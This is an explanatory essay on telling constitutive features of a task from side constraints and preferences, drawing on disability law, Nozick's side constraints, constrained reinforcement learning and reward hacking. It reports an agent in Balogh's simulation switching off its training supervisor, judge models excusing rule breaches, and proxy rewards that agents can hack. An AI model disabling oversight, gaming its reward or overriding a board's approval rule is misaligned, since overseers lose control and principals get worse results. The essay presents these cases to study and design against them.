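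Justice Anthony Kennedy accepted in an unpublished separate opinion, now among Stevens's papers at the Library of Congress, that some rules are essential and others peripheral. But he thought a court should decide which kind a rule is by examining the game, not the player. He argued that using Martin's exhaustion to decide whether the walking rule was fundamental would create an artificial second tier of rules for every game. He also thought the Tour could be expected to know which rules were integral to golf but had no expertise on disability. In a letter to Stevens, Kennedy worried that runners might ask for head starts. Stevens answered that nobody needs a head start to take part in a race, and that a race's length is as fundamental to it as shot-making is to golf.

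Kennedy withdrew the draft after Stevens agreed to a footnote. Under the footnote, courts in routine cases may end the inquiry after deciding whether the rule is essential, and might instead consider the details of a disability when they ask whether a change is reasonable or necessary. Kennedy's distinction is also useful outside the law. An agent's good reason for requesting an exception to a limit does not make the limit incidental.

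### The essential functions of a job

Under the same Act, a disabled person is qualified for a job if they can perform its "essential functions", with or without a reasonable accommodation. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), a US government agency, defines these as the job's fundamental duties, excluding marginal functions. The EEOC's *Regulations to Implement the Equal Employment Provisions* give three reasons why a function may be essential, though there can be others. The job may exist so that someone performs the function, few employees may be available to share it, or it may be so specialised that the employer hired the person for that expertise.

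The regulations also list seven kinds of evidence:

- the employer's judgement
- a job description written before the employer advertised the job or interviewed applicants
- the time that workers spend on the function
- the consequences of not requiring it
- the terms of any collective bargaining agreement
- the experience of people who held the job before
- the experience of people who now hold similar jobs

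The EEOC's *Appendix to 29 CFR Part 1630* starts with whether the employer actually requires employees in the position to perform the function. If an employer calls typing essential but has never required anyone in that position to type, that is evidence that typing is not essential. The next question is whether removing the function would fundamentally alter the position. Proofreading is essential to a job that consists only of proofreading documents, because nothing would remain without it.

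A function can be essential even if people rarely perform it. Firefighters may seldom carry an unconscious adult out of a burning building, but the consequences would be serious if they couldn't. Recordings of a hundred ordinary shifts might include no rescues, so an agent that learned the job from them could treat strength as optional.

The regulations give the employer less power than Scalia would have given the Tour. An employer that demands 75 words a minute from its typists need not explain why 65 would be too slow, but it must show that it enforces the standard. The Ninth Circuit's *ADA—Ability to Perform Essential Functions*, a model instruction for juries in the western United States, requires jurors to consider the employer's judgement. Its commentary quotes a ruling that an employer cannot turn a condition of employment into an essential function merely by putting it in a job description.

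These tests are designed to find duties, so they are better at finding constitutive features than side constraints. A cashier must not steal from the till, but the tests would miss this constraint because refraining from theft takes up no working time and is not why the position exists.

### Four questions

The court case and the regulations suggest four questions about any feature of a task:

1. Removal: would the task still count as done without the feature?
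2. Purpose: what is the feature for, and could something else serve that purpose?
3. Exchange: would the principal give up the feature to get more of the goal?
4. Authority: who has the standing to decide?

The removal question comes from Stevens's test for an essential aspect of golf and from the EEOC's test of whether a position would be fundamentally different without a function. The purpose question comes from the findings on fatigue. Stevens's concern about giving one player an advantage is also relevant to purpose, because a tournament exists to compare players fairly. The authority question comes from Scalia, Kennedy and the weight that the regulations give to an employer's judgement. Neither source has a separate exchange question, although the Tour made such an exchange when it allowed carts to speed up play. Adding that question and combining all four is an original synthesis, not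 an established legal test.

A feature is constitutive if the task would not count as done without it. Otherwise, it could be either a side constraint or incidental, and the exchange question helps to tell which. People will give up an incidental feature for almost any gain, but they may refuse to give up a side constraint for any gain in the goal. The purpose question shows which substitutes might be acceptable. The Los Angeles Times report mentions a deaf Olympic swimmer who could not hear the starting gun and used a flashing light instead. The gun's purpose was to tell every swimmer when to start, and the light did that equally well.

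In the laptop task, the questions give these answers:

| Feature | Removal: done without it? | Purpose | Exchange: give it up for more space? | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 GB of usable space before the flight | No | Room for new files on the trip | Does not apply, since this is the goal | The user |
| The photos survive | Yes | Keeping the pictures | Almost certainly not | The user and anyone else who owns the photos |
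| No purchase on the card | Yes | Control over spending | Perhaps, if storage is cheap | The cardholder |
| Downloads folder goes first | Yes | Finding unwanted files quickly | Yes | The agent may choose |

The purchase shows why we need to ask about authority separately. Predicting that the user would happily pay a few pounds for storage is not the same as having their agreement, even though the prediction may well be right. The difference matters especially when the agent could have asked.

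The answer to the removal question depends on how one describes the task. If the task is "free 20 GB", then 12 GB is not enough. If the user wanted room for three films of 4 GB each, 12 GB is enough for that purpose, though still less than the user asked for. Similarly, walking is not part of "golf" as Stevens described it, but it is part of "golf in which everyone walks". Anyone can make a feature essential by including it in the description, or inessential by leaving it out. The regulations offer a partial remedy by counting as evidence job descriptions that employers wrote before they advertised or interviewed, when they had less reason to tailor the wording to one applicant. An agent can similarly go back to the user's original request, which the user wrote before the agent found a shortcut that made another description attractive.

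### A payment that needs two people

The four questions can also have conflicting answers. In another invented case, a charity's treasurer asks an agent to pay 200 invoices by Friday. The board requires a second person to approve any payment over £500, which applies to 30 of the invoices. The only other approver is away until Monday but has left a password saved on the office computer. The agent also has a fraud check that caught more errors in past audits than the approver did.

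The suppliers would receive their money without the second approval, so the approval is not part of paying them. If it is meant to catch fraud and mistakes, the agent's software seems to do that better. The treasurer would gladly give up the approval, because paying the 30 invoices late will cost £30 each, or £900 in total. The answers to three of the questions therefore seem to support paying without it. The answer to the authority question does not, because the board made the rule and the treasurer has no power to waive it.

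The agent should weigh the answers instead of counting them. The treasurer's willingness to skip the approval should count for little, because the rule limits, among other things, what the treasurer can do alone. The claim that software is a good substitute is based on the agent's own guess about why the board made the rule. The agent should pay the other 170 invoices and tell the treasurer which 30 are waiting, so that the treasurer can ask the board for an exception. Logging in as the absent approver would create a record of an approval that never happened.

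### Can a rule's purpose override its wording?

The agent's best argument for skipping the approval is that this would break the rule's wording but not defeat its purpose. Legal philosophers have argued since 1958 about when that is a good reason. That year, H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. Hart held that general words need a core of settled meaning, or people could not communicate with them at all. A car is clearly within the core of "vehicle". Around the core is a "penumbra" of debatable cases, such as bicycles, roller skates and toy cars, where judges have to consider what the rule ought to cover.

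Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that even the easy cases are easy only because readers can see roughly what the rule is for. He asked whether the rule would keep out a working army truck that local patriots wanted to mount on a pedestal as a war memorial. He also imagined a law that makes it an offence to sleep in a railway station. At three in the morning, a passenger waiting for a delayed train dozes off sitting upright. Another man settles down with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. By the wording, only the passenger has broken the law. Fuller suggested that a judge could free the passenger and fine the other man without being unfaithful to the law.

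Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers Fuller's sleeping passenger in the station a better example than his memorial truck. A truck fixed to a pedestal may no longer be a vehicle, whereas the passenger was certainly asleep. Schauer also thinks that Fuller's examples count against Fuller's own account of language. The truck is a puzzle only because "vehicle" already has a meaning apart from the rule's purpose. Nobody would wonder whether the rule forbids a memorial bed of poppies. A rule's wording can therefore be clear and still give a bad result, and officials have to decide what to do about it.

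Hart later conceded that a legal system could use a rule's purpose to determine its core cases, but did not accept that every legal system must. Schauer argues that it is sometimes right to accept a bad result from following a rule, because the alternative is to let judges, bureaucrats or police officers change the rule whenever they think, perhaps mistakenly, that they know a better outcome.

Suppose that skipping the approval saves £30 on each sound payment but loses £2,000 on each bad payment that the approver would have stopped. If a fraction p of the payments are sound, the average gain per payment is 30p − 2,000(1 − p). Skipping approval therefore saves money on average only if p is above about 98.5%. An agent that is right 95 times in 100 would lose the charity an average of £71.50 per payment, even though nearly every exception would look sensible afterwards.

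Purposes are also hard to identify because a rule can have several. Fuller noted that the park rule might protect quiet or prevent injuries. A silent electric car would preserve the quiet but could still injure someone. Purposes also differ in how general they are. The approval rule may exist to catch errors, which software could do in place of the second person, or to make two people answerable for every large payment, which software cannot do. More generally, the board wants to help the people the charity serves, and saving £900 would do that. An agent can get whichever answer it prefers by choosing how general a purpose to consider. According to Schauer, Hart's concession covered only the immediate purpose of a particular rule, while Fuller was probably more willing to appeal to the purpose of law as a whole. A rule limits an agent less when the agent may appeal to more general purposes.

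A more detailed rule does not remove the problem. *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning* (2024), which applies Hart's ideas to AI systems, points out that definitions and exceptions need further definitions and exceptions, a problem that is much worse for abstract terms such as "helpfulness" than for "vehicle". Even a precise term can become vague when something unforeseen happens, which the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called "open texture". J. L. Austin's example was a bird that meets every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes.

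Experiments suggest that ordinary people consider both a rule's wording and its purpose when they judge whether someone has broken it. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes a study in which someone bans shoes in a flat to keep the floor clean. A guest in brand-new shoes breaks the rule as worded but does not defeat its purpose. Earlier studies found that language models' judgements correlate very highly with people's. But repeated answers from one model vary less than answers from a group of people, so a model may give a consistent verdict on a case that divides its users.

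Language models can also apply rules too strictly or too leniently. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a paper on models that refuse to help people get around unjust or absurd rules, gives the example of a parent who wants to bring a child's motorised wheelchair into a park that bans vehicles. A model that considers only the wording would apply the ban. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) reports the opposite tendency in models that judge whether behaviour breaks a rule. The researchers gave each model the same scenario with the rule alone and with the full set of rules. With the full set, verdicts changed significantly for 64.9% to 78.9% of the rules, depending on the model, and almost always became more lenient. One of the affected rules requires an AI system to act within an agreed scope of autonomy. Some leniency may be correct, because one rule can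 limit another. But a designer who uses such a judge should test each rule both alone and in the full set, or the judge may excuse breaches it was meant to catch.

### Principals who do not know or have not said

The exchange question relies on principals knowing what they would give up. A user who says that no amount of disk space is worth losing a photo may have deleted a dozen blurred ones last week. Both the statement and the deletions are evidence, but an agent couldn't use either to work out how much disk space would justify deleting other photos in the library, and the user has probably never had to think about it.

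A principal's past exceptions can mislead too. Stevens inferred from the Tour's own use of carts that walking was not indispensable. Scalia warned that sports bodies would respond by writing the same rules for every level of play and never granting an exception voluntarily. An agent's users could also stop granting exceptions. If they let it delete one old album and it then treats every photo as negotiable, they have a reason to refuse its next request, even a harmless one.

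Deferring to authority works best when one person is in charge and has stated a decision. In golf, the authorities disagreed. The Tour refused to let Martin use a cart in its tournaments, while the USGA opposed him in the lawsuit but voluntarily let him use one in its own events, including the US Open. Two people who share a laptop may also disagree about the photos, so an agent that takes orders from one of them cannot assume that the other has agreed.

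Scalia's approach is no help when the principal has said nothing. The Tour had printed a rule that players must walk, but the laptop user never mentioned the photos. An agent can't infer from this silence that the photos are unimportant or that every file must stay. Much of the evidence on the EEOC list is still available, because it does not depend on what the employer says. Losing the photos would have serious and perhaps permanent consequences, even if nobody has opened them for a year, whereas programs can rebuild caches. An agent that cannot reach the user before boarding can therefore start by deleting the caches it expects to stay small afterwards, and leave the photos alone even if it frees less than 20 GB.

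## Side constraints, goals and costs

An agent that leaves the photos alone, even though it then frees less than 20 GB, puts keeping the photos ahead of freeing space. A designer can produce this behaviour through the objective, the reward or the agent's permissions. The agent acts the same way under all three in simple cases, but differently when one breach would prevent several others or when it is unsure whether an act is a breach.

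### The sheriff and the mob

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the term "side constraint" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), in an argument about rights. Critics of utilitarianism often object that it would let officials punish an innocent person to save a neighbourhood from a vengeful mob. A utilitarian might answer by counting rights violations as bad outcomes and minimising their weighted total. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and pointed out that it would still let officials punish the innocent person, because a mob that kills and burns would violate more rights than they would.

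*Some Ruminations on Rights* gives a version with numbers. A sheriff in a small southern town does not know who committed a murder, but a lynch mob will hang five people unless the sheriff frames one person for it. A sheriff whose goal is to minimise rights violations has to frame someone, because one violation is fewer than five.

Nozick's alternative limits which acts are allowed instead of scoring outcomes. The sheriff first rules out every act that violates a constraint C, then chooses the remaining act that best serves a goal G. This rules out framing someone but still allows the sheriff to call for reinforcements. *Nozick on Rights*, a set of Pomona College lecture notes, explains that the sheriff does not face conflicting constraints, because on Nozick's view people must not kill but have no duty to stop others from killing. The sheriff may therefore save the five by permitted means,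 but is not required to.

An office agent could face the same choice if reading one employee's private messages without permission would stop a leak of five other people's messages. If its objective is to minimize privacy breaches, it reads the employee's messages. If it is under a constraint not to read private messages without permission, it leaves them alone and warns someone about the leak.

### Why refuse one violation to prevent five?

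Nozick himself raised the objection that, if violations of C matter so much, it seems irrational to refuse to commit one that would prevent several more. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology, after the family of moral theories on which some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. *Paradox of Deontology* (Hurley, 2013) describes a version in which wronging one victim would set off events that stop two other people from wronging two more.

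Nozick's reply draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that people are ends and not merely means. Someone who goes to the dentist accepts pain now to avoid worse pain later, so the same person is hurt and benefits, but the person whom the sheriff frames is harmed to benefit others. There is no larger social being whose gain could make up for that person's loss.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* objects that a utilitarian need not believe in a social being. A utilitarian can simply hold that less harm is better than more, whoever suffers it, and treat the dentist example as the special case in which only one person is involved. The entry also points out that even if nobody has a duty to sacrifice themselves for others, it does not follow that anyone who imposes the sacrifice does wrong. The five people whom the mob will hang are separate individuals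 too, so the separateness of individuals does not by itself settle the case against them.

Another reply denies that there is a paradox. According to the same entry, the refusal looks paradoxical only if killing is wrong because of its bad results, since five killings then have worse results than one. If the wrong lies in what the killer does to the victim, the fact that other people are about to do something similar doesn't make the sheriff's act any less wrong. Hurley's version of the intuition is that everyone has the same duty not to wrong others, and that preventing other people's wrongs does not excuse anyone from it. This reply shows that the refusal is consistent, but it gives someone who thinks that only results matter little reason to accept the refusal.

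A third approach still maximises the good but lets what is good differ from one agent to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* notes that some consequentialists, including Amartya Sen, take this approach. The sheriff could then count "I frame someone" as worse than "the mob hangs someone". Nozick considered the extreme case, in which an agent gives infinite negative weight to its own violations, and dismissed it as a gimmick for disguising a constraint as a goal.

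This matters to the designer of a reward function, who has to decide whose violations to count. A penalty for every breach in the office makes the agent read the employee's messages, while a penalty for only the agent's own breaches does not. But even the second penalty allows the agent to commit one breach today if it expects that to prevent five of its own tomorrow, whereas Nozick's constraint rules out today's breach.

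A designer can also have a practical reason to want an agent to refuse, whether or not Kant was right. If people know that an agent will commit one violation to prevent five, anyone who can credibly threaten five can make it commit one. The mob can do this to a sheriff who minimises violations.

None of this shows that a constraint must hold whatever the consequences. Nozick left open whether people may violate side constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". Rawling, in *Deontology*, describes philosophers who accept only threshold constraints, which forbid an act until the stakes reach a certain point. Such a constraint might forbid framing one person to save five but allow it to save a million. *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) praises Nozick's account of how constraints work but criticizes him for sliding from "to some extent"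 to "entirely". The complaint seems fair, since most people who would refuse to frame one person to save five have not thereby agreed to refuse whatever the stakes.

When a violation is certain, a threshold constraint works like a fixed penalty. An agent that breaks the constraint only when the good at stake exceeds 1,000 makes the same choice as an agent that subtracts 1,000 from the value of any option that breaks it. The equivalence fails when the violation is only possible. The expected penalty shrinks in proportion to the risk, but a threshold on the stakes does not determine what the agent should do about a 5% chance of violation.

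### When nobody can be sure

Smith and Jackson (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raised this problem with the case of a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. The only way to save them is to shoot the skier, but the rescuer knows only the probability that the skier is acting deliberately. If it is deliberate, the skier is a murderer and the rescuer may shoot. If not, shooting would intentionally kill an innocent person, which an absolutist holds to be wrong whatever the consequences.

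In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, Huemer (2010) sets out three ways an absolutist could treat acts that only risk a violation, and finds fault with each. If any chance of a violation rules out an act, almost nothing is permissible, because any act might break a forgotten promise and any file an agent deletes might hold the only copy of a photo. If the prohibition applies only when a violation is certain, it almost never applies.

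The remaining answer is a threshold on probability. Suppose an agent may not do anything with more than a 1% chance of destroying a photo. A deletion with a 0.9% chance is permissible, but 20 such deletions have about a 16.5% chance of destroying at least one photo if the risks are independent. Huemer objects more generally that a threshold can permit act A whether or not one does B, and B whether or not one does A, yet forbid doing both.

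Criminal courts have this problem on a large scale. Elizabeth Anscombe held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person. But a court can convict people only if it accepts less than absolute certainty, and the people who set it up know that it will then almost certainly punish some innocent people over the years.

Some absolutists try to avoid the problem of uncertainty by forbidding only harm that the agent intends, since people can often be sure of their intentions when they are unsure of the results. A pilot who bombs a military target may not know whether civilians are inside but does know that killing them is not the aim. Huemer answers that people cannot be completely certain even of their intentions, and that this approach fails when the doubt is about the victim's innocence. The rescuer certainly intends to shoot the skier but does not know whether the skier is innocent.

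Nozick saw that risk was a serious difficulty for a theory of rights. If an act violates someone's rights when its expected harm (the probability times the size of the harm) reaches a fixed level, the theory has to set that level, and a tradition that counts the theft of a penny as a violation has no obvious way to do so. Charles Fried suggested that people would agree to let each other impose normal risks of death because everyone gains the same freedom in return. Nozick thought this unfair to children who die from such risks, since they never get a comparable benefit. The exchange is even harder to justify when an AI agent's principal receives the gains while strangers bear the risks.

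Part of Nozick's answer was to permit some risky acts if the actor compensates people. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry on Nozick explains this with a legal distinction. A property rule protects what someone owns by requiring their consent, while a liability rule lets others override the owner's choice if they pay for the loss. A penalty in a reward function resembles a liability rule, except that the victim gets nothing when, for example, an agent loses 50 points for destroying their photo.

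A threshold on probability can also seem arbitrary, since a 27% risk is hardly different from a 28% one. In *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, Tarsney derives a threshold from stochastic dominance instead of picking one. One option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some level. In one example, someone has tickets to a game this afternoon but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. If there was no promise, going to the game is worth 20 and painting is worth 5. Keeping a promise ranks above both, and breaking one ranks below both. Painting then dominates going to the game exactly when the chance of a promise is 50% or more.

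This removes the arbitrariness, but dominance doesn't settle cases where the chance is below 50%. A user who would object to a 5% risk to the photos needs a stricter rule. Tarsney also calls his answer to the problem of combined acts imperfect. Martin Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, looks for a solution in the nature of risk instead of the nature of rights, and argues that probability is not the only way to think about how risky an act is.

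### A price, a budget and a ranking

Machine learning has several ways to trade reward against constraint violations, which can be compared using one invented example. An agent does the same job many times. The ordinary method yields a reward of 0 and never violates the constraint. A shortcut yields 4 but has a 5% risk of violating it.

The simplest approach subtracts a penalty from the reward. The agent maximises J_R(π) − βJ_C(π), where J_R(π) is the expected reward of a policy π, J_C(π) is its expected number of violations, and β is the penalty for each violation. With a penalty of 50, the expected loss is 0.05 × 50 = 2.5, less than the shortcut's gain of 4, so the agent takes the shortcut. With a penalty of 100, the expected loss is 5, and the agent uses the ordinary method. If the shortcut's gain rises to 8, the agent takes it again, although the risk is the same.

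A constrained Markov decision process limits violations separately from the reward. The agent maximises J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the highest expected cost the designer will accept. Here each violation has a cost of 1. The shortcut gains 4 but carries a 5% risk of a violation, so if d is 0.01 per job, the agent cannot always take it, however large the gain. But the limit applies to the policy as a whole, and a policy can choose at random. If the agent takes the shortcut on a fraction x of jobs, the expected cost per job is 0.05x, which is within the limit if x is at most 0.2. The best policy therefore takes the shortcut on one job in five, on average, and gains an average of 0.8 per job.

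The usual way to find such a policy is to turn the limit back into a price, using an expression called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is a penalty that the algorithm raises when the policy exceeds the limit and lowers, though never below zero, when the policy is below it. In the example, the Lagrangian is (4 − 0.05λ)x + 0.01λ. If λ is below 80, the agent does best by always taking the shortcut, and if λ is above 80, by never taking it. At exactly 80, every choice of x scores the same, so no fixed penalty makes taking the shortcut one time in five the uniquely best choice, and the limit has to determine that share. When the gain rises to 8, the critical value of λ rises to 160 and the share stays at one in five. With a fixed penalty, the number of violations can therefore change with the gain, whereas a cap fixes the expected number and lets the penalty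 change.

The third approach ranks the aims. The agent first finds the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve, C\*, and then maximises reward among the policies whose expected cost is at most C\* + δ, where δ is called the slack. With no slack, the agent never takes the shortcut, because the ordinary method has no risk. With a slack of 0.01, it takes the shortcut one time in five, as it does under the cap.

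A cap and a ranking give different results when no option is safe enough. Suppose the ordinary method has a 2% risk. No policy can meet a cap of 1%, so the formula doesn't determine what the agent should do. Under a ranking without slack, the agent uses the ordinary method, and a slack of one percentage point lets it take the shortcut one time in three. *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021) adds a similar fallback to a cap. The agent takes the best-performing action that is safe enough, or the least unsafe action if none is.

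The table shows how often the agent takes the original shortcut, which has a 5% risk, at three levels of gain. The last row shows a veto, which rules out any single act with a risk above 1%.

| Rule | Gain of 0.04 | Gain of 4 | Gain of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 50 | Never | Always | Always |
| Penalty of 100 | Never | Never | Always |
| Cap of 1% on expected violations | One in five | One in five | One in five |
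| Ranking, no slack | Never | Never | Never |
| Ranking, slack of 0.01 | One in five | One in five | One in five |
| Veto on acts with a risk above 1% | Never | Never | Never |

The column for a gain of 0.04 shows a weakness of caps. A penalty of 50 stops the agent from taking a 5% risk for such a small gain, but a cap does not, because any gain is worth the risk to the agent while there is budget left. A designer who wants a cap can add a penalty to discourage such risks.

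Penalties and caps on violations both differ from Nozick's side constraints, because an agent that accepts the penalty or stays within the cap can commit a violation without doing anything wrong by its own objective. Ranking the avoidance of violations first, with no slack, is stricter, but it still makes having few violations a goal. If the objective also counts other people's violations, the sheriff will frame someone to prevent more of them. The veto is the closest match, since it discards acts before comparing the rest. However, it is open to Huemer's problem of combined acts: it allows any number of acts that each carry a 0.9% risk, even when their combined risk is high.

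The period that a cap covers also matters. An agent that takes the shortcut on 20 of 100 jobs stays within a cap of 1% per job on average, but has about a 64% chance of at least one violation. If the cap is instead an expected cost of 0.01 over all 100 jobs together, it allows only a one-in-five chance of taking the shortcut once.

Because a cap applies to a whole course of action, an algorithm that checks one step at a time can keep switching policies without ever settling on one. Lee and colleagues give an example with a cap of 85% on the probability of failure, where the agent can go left, which is faster, or right. By their formulas, always going left fails about 89% of the time, but going left once and right from then on fails about 82% of the time. An agent whose current policy is to go right therefore judges left acceptable and adopts it as its policy. It then finds that always going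 left exceeds the cap and switches back, and the cycle repeats. Their algorithm uses recursive constraints to prevent this. They also require the agent to do the same thing every time it is in the same state, because such a policy is easier to explain. That requirement would rule out the random one-in-five policy in the shortcut example.

### When a penalty is large enough

Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, proves when a penalty works as well as a veto. The paper builds on Geoffrey Hinton's suggestion that AI should have something like maternal instincts, and studies a small simulated world in which an agent has its own task but people sometimes need water. If the agent's values for its actions can lie anywhere between −M and M, a penalty on forbidden actions guarantees a permitted choice only if it exceeds 2M. In the worst case, the forbidden action is worth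 M and the best permitted one is worth −M, so the penalty must exceed the difference between them.

If the agent's values have no upper limit, no finite penalty can always prevent it from preferring harm. In one of Balogh's comparisons, serving someone water is worth 3. With a penalty of 10, the agent prefers harm once its own task is worth more than 13. With a penalty of 1,000, that threshold rises to 1,003. Multiplying the value of a harmful action by a small positive number fails in the same way, since a large enough reward still outweighs the reduction.

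Balogh's result concerns acts that are certain to be forbidden. When a violation is only possible, the penalty has to be larger, because the agent multiplies it by the risk. If the shortcut can never gain more than 8, a penalty above 160 always stops an agent facing a 5% risk, but a risk of 0.1% requires a penalty above 8,000. That penalty would also stop the agent from taking a 0.06% risk to gain 4, a trade many principals would accept. Long tasks require still larger penalties. An agent that can earn 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99, can earn a discounted total of up to 100, so a penalty that outweighs the reward for one step may not outweigh the reward for the rest of the task.

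More generally, suppose the agent chooses from a finite set of policies. A penalty produces the same behaviour as a ranking without slack if it exceeds the largest difference in reward between any two policies, divided by the smallest non-zero difference in expected violations between any two. A designer can calculate this threshold for a board game or a small simulation, but nobody knows either difference for an agent with access to the internet and a payment card.

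No finite benefit can outweigh an infinite penalty, but such a penalty brings back the problem of zero tolerance. Any act with a positive risk of incurring it has an expected value of minus infinity, so an agent that maximises expected value cannot prefer a risk of 0.001% to one of 50%. Tarsney also assigns minus infinity to prohibited acts, but compares options by dominance, which can still distinguish the two risks.

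Finite values are enough to create a strict priority, as another of Balogh's constructions shows. The designer rescales the agent's values so that every permitted action scores between 1 and 2 and every forbidden one between 0 and 1, keeping the order within each group. The agent then always chooses the permitted action it values most, even if a forbidden one scored far higher before the rescaling.

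A veto can still fail if it checks only the next step. In Balogh's simulation, the agent must serve a request for water within two steps, and the water may be poisoned. If it is poisoned and the agent spends the first step on its own task, it harms no one yet, but on the second step it can only serve poisoned water or miss the deadline. An agent whose veto checked only immediate harm made this mistake, although it could have avoided harm by replacing the water first. With a veto that took later options into account, the agents caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

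The veto also protects only what the designer has listed. Balogh gave the agent a way to switch off the supervisor that was training it, after which nothing would interrupt the agent's own task. When the reward for helping was less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own task, the agent got more reward by switching the supervisor off, which did not violate the constraint on harming people. A designer must therefore decide separately whether the agent may interfere with whoever enforces the constraint.

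### Choosing a form for each kind of limit

A constitutive feature belongs in the condition for success. In the laptop task, suppose the designer rewards the agent with 1 point for each gigabyte it frees and deducts 5 points if it finishes after take-off. Freeing 40 GB late earns 35 points, more than the 20 points for freeing the 20 GB the user asked for on time. The agent should earn nothing for the job unless it frees enough space on time. A veto would also be wrong here, because an agent with a 70% chance of freeing enough space should usually try. An honest failure violates no constraint, and the agent should report it.

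A side constraint should be enforced with a veto on acts the agent can recognise as violations, such as deleting the photo library. The remaining risk, for instance that a folder of caches contains a photo, should be capped over the whole job. The agent also needs a fallback for when every option carries some risk. In the laptop example, the fallback is usually to stop and ask. The principal should not set the cap alone if someone else would bear the loss.

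Some limits can be traded off against gains, but only on terms that another person sets. Nozick imagined borrowing a tool on the condition that the borrower not use it in a certain way unless the gain exceeds a specified amount. The ban on using the saved card could become such a limit if the user said that the agent may spend up to £5 to avoid deleting anything important. Until then the ban is a veto, and the agent should not decide for itself how much benefit would justify using the card.

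Developers often divide limits into hard and soft constraints, which can hide this difference. In *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) define hard constraints as conditions an AI system must satisfy. Soft constraints may allow exceptions, leave discretion over how to satisfy them, or let the system weigh them against other considerations. In their healthcare case, applicable clinical practice requirements can be hard constraints on a care plan, while advice from an optional handbook can be soft.

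Only balancing requires putting a weight on violations of the constraint. An exception requires someone with the authority to grant it, and discretion requires a choice among several acceptable ways of complying. A constraint can also be strictly binding on the agent while people remain free to change it. In the three case studies by Xu and colleagues, the constraints that human experts could change were institutional ones, such as an organisation's own procedures. The charity's rule about second approvals is such a constraint, since the agent must follow it but the board can amend it.

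A mere preference should be expressed as a penalty. Suppose the user would rather keep the old installers, because each takes ten minutes to download again, but would give them up for enough space. The designer can penalize the agent for each installer it deletes and let it weigh the penalty against the space gained. If the penalty is twice what it should be, the agent may keep a few installers that the user would have given up, and spend longer looking for space elsewhere.

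## What can be left out of a reward

The designer could leave the installers out of the reward instead of setting a penalty for each one deleted. Every reward function leaves out most of the world, and a short one is easier to write and check. The designer can safely leave out the order in which the agent clears folders, because the user does not care about it. The installers are a harder case because the user cares about them slightly. If the reward omits them, an agent could earn more reward while serving the user worse.

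### A robot that skips the kitchen

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give this danger a precise definition. Let J₁(π) be the expected return of a policy π under the true reward, which covers everything the principal cares about, and let J₂(π) be its expected return under a proxy. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

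J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if moving from some policy π′ to another policy π raises the proxy return but lowers the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give two policies the same score even if the principal would rank one higher.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and nothing for the kitchen, is unhackable because no combination of rooms earns more points than another with more clean rooms. The robot may still leave the kitchen dirty. A proxy that gives one point for the attic and nothing for the other rooms is hackable because cleaning only the attic earns more than cleaning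 the other two rooms, although the owner prefers two clean rooms to one.

Ignoring differences in value can cause the same problem. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2 to the owner, a proxy that counts them equally is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3, the proxy gives two points for the attic and bedroom together and one for the kitchen, although the owner values the kitchen more (3 against 2.5). Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a designer can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail that stays in. The photos clearly fail that test, but the installers might pass it.

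### When the robot can act at random

The kitchen can safely be left out of the reward only because the robot always cleans a fixed set of rooms. Suppose it can also choose rooms at random. One policy cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time. The proxy reward is 1 for the first policy and 0.9 on average for the second. Their values to the owner are 1 and 1.9, so the proxy is now hackable because it ranks the worse policy higher.

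Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two rewards are unhackable only if one is trivial or the two are equivalent. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, as a constant reward does. Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order, as when one is double the other.

The proof is easiest to follow for an agent that can pick a policy at random at the start and then keep to it. Suppose the rewards are unhackable and neither is trivial. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Let the agent follow the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, both expected returns rise steadily. Any other policy π has the same true return as the mixture at some λ = α, and the same proxy return as the mixture at some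 λ = β. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them has a higher return than π under one reward and a lower return under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So α must equal β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and colleagues extend the result to agents that choose each action from the current state alone. They use the fact that a policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in that state.

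Under the theorem, a designer can safely leave out incidental features but not weak preferences. Leaving out the order of the folders changes no ranking, so the shortened reward is equivalent to the full one. But if the user values the installers even slightly, leaving them out changes some rankings and so can never be safe in this strict sense. The definition does not consider the size of the loss. If an agent deletes an installer to gain a few megabytes, the user loses only ten minutes, but this counts as hacking just as losing the photo library would.

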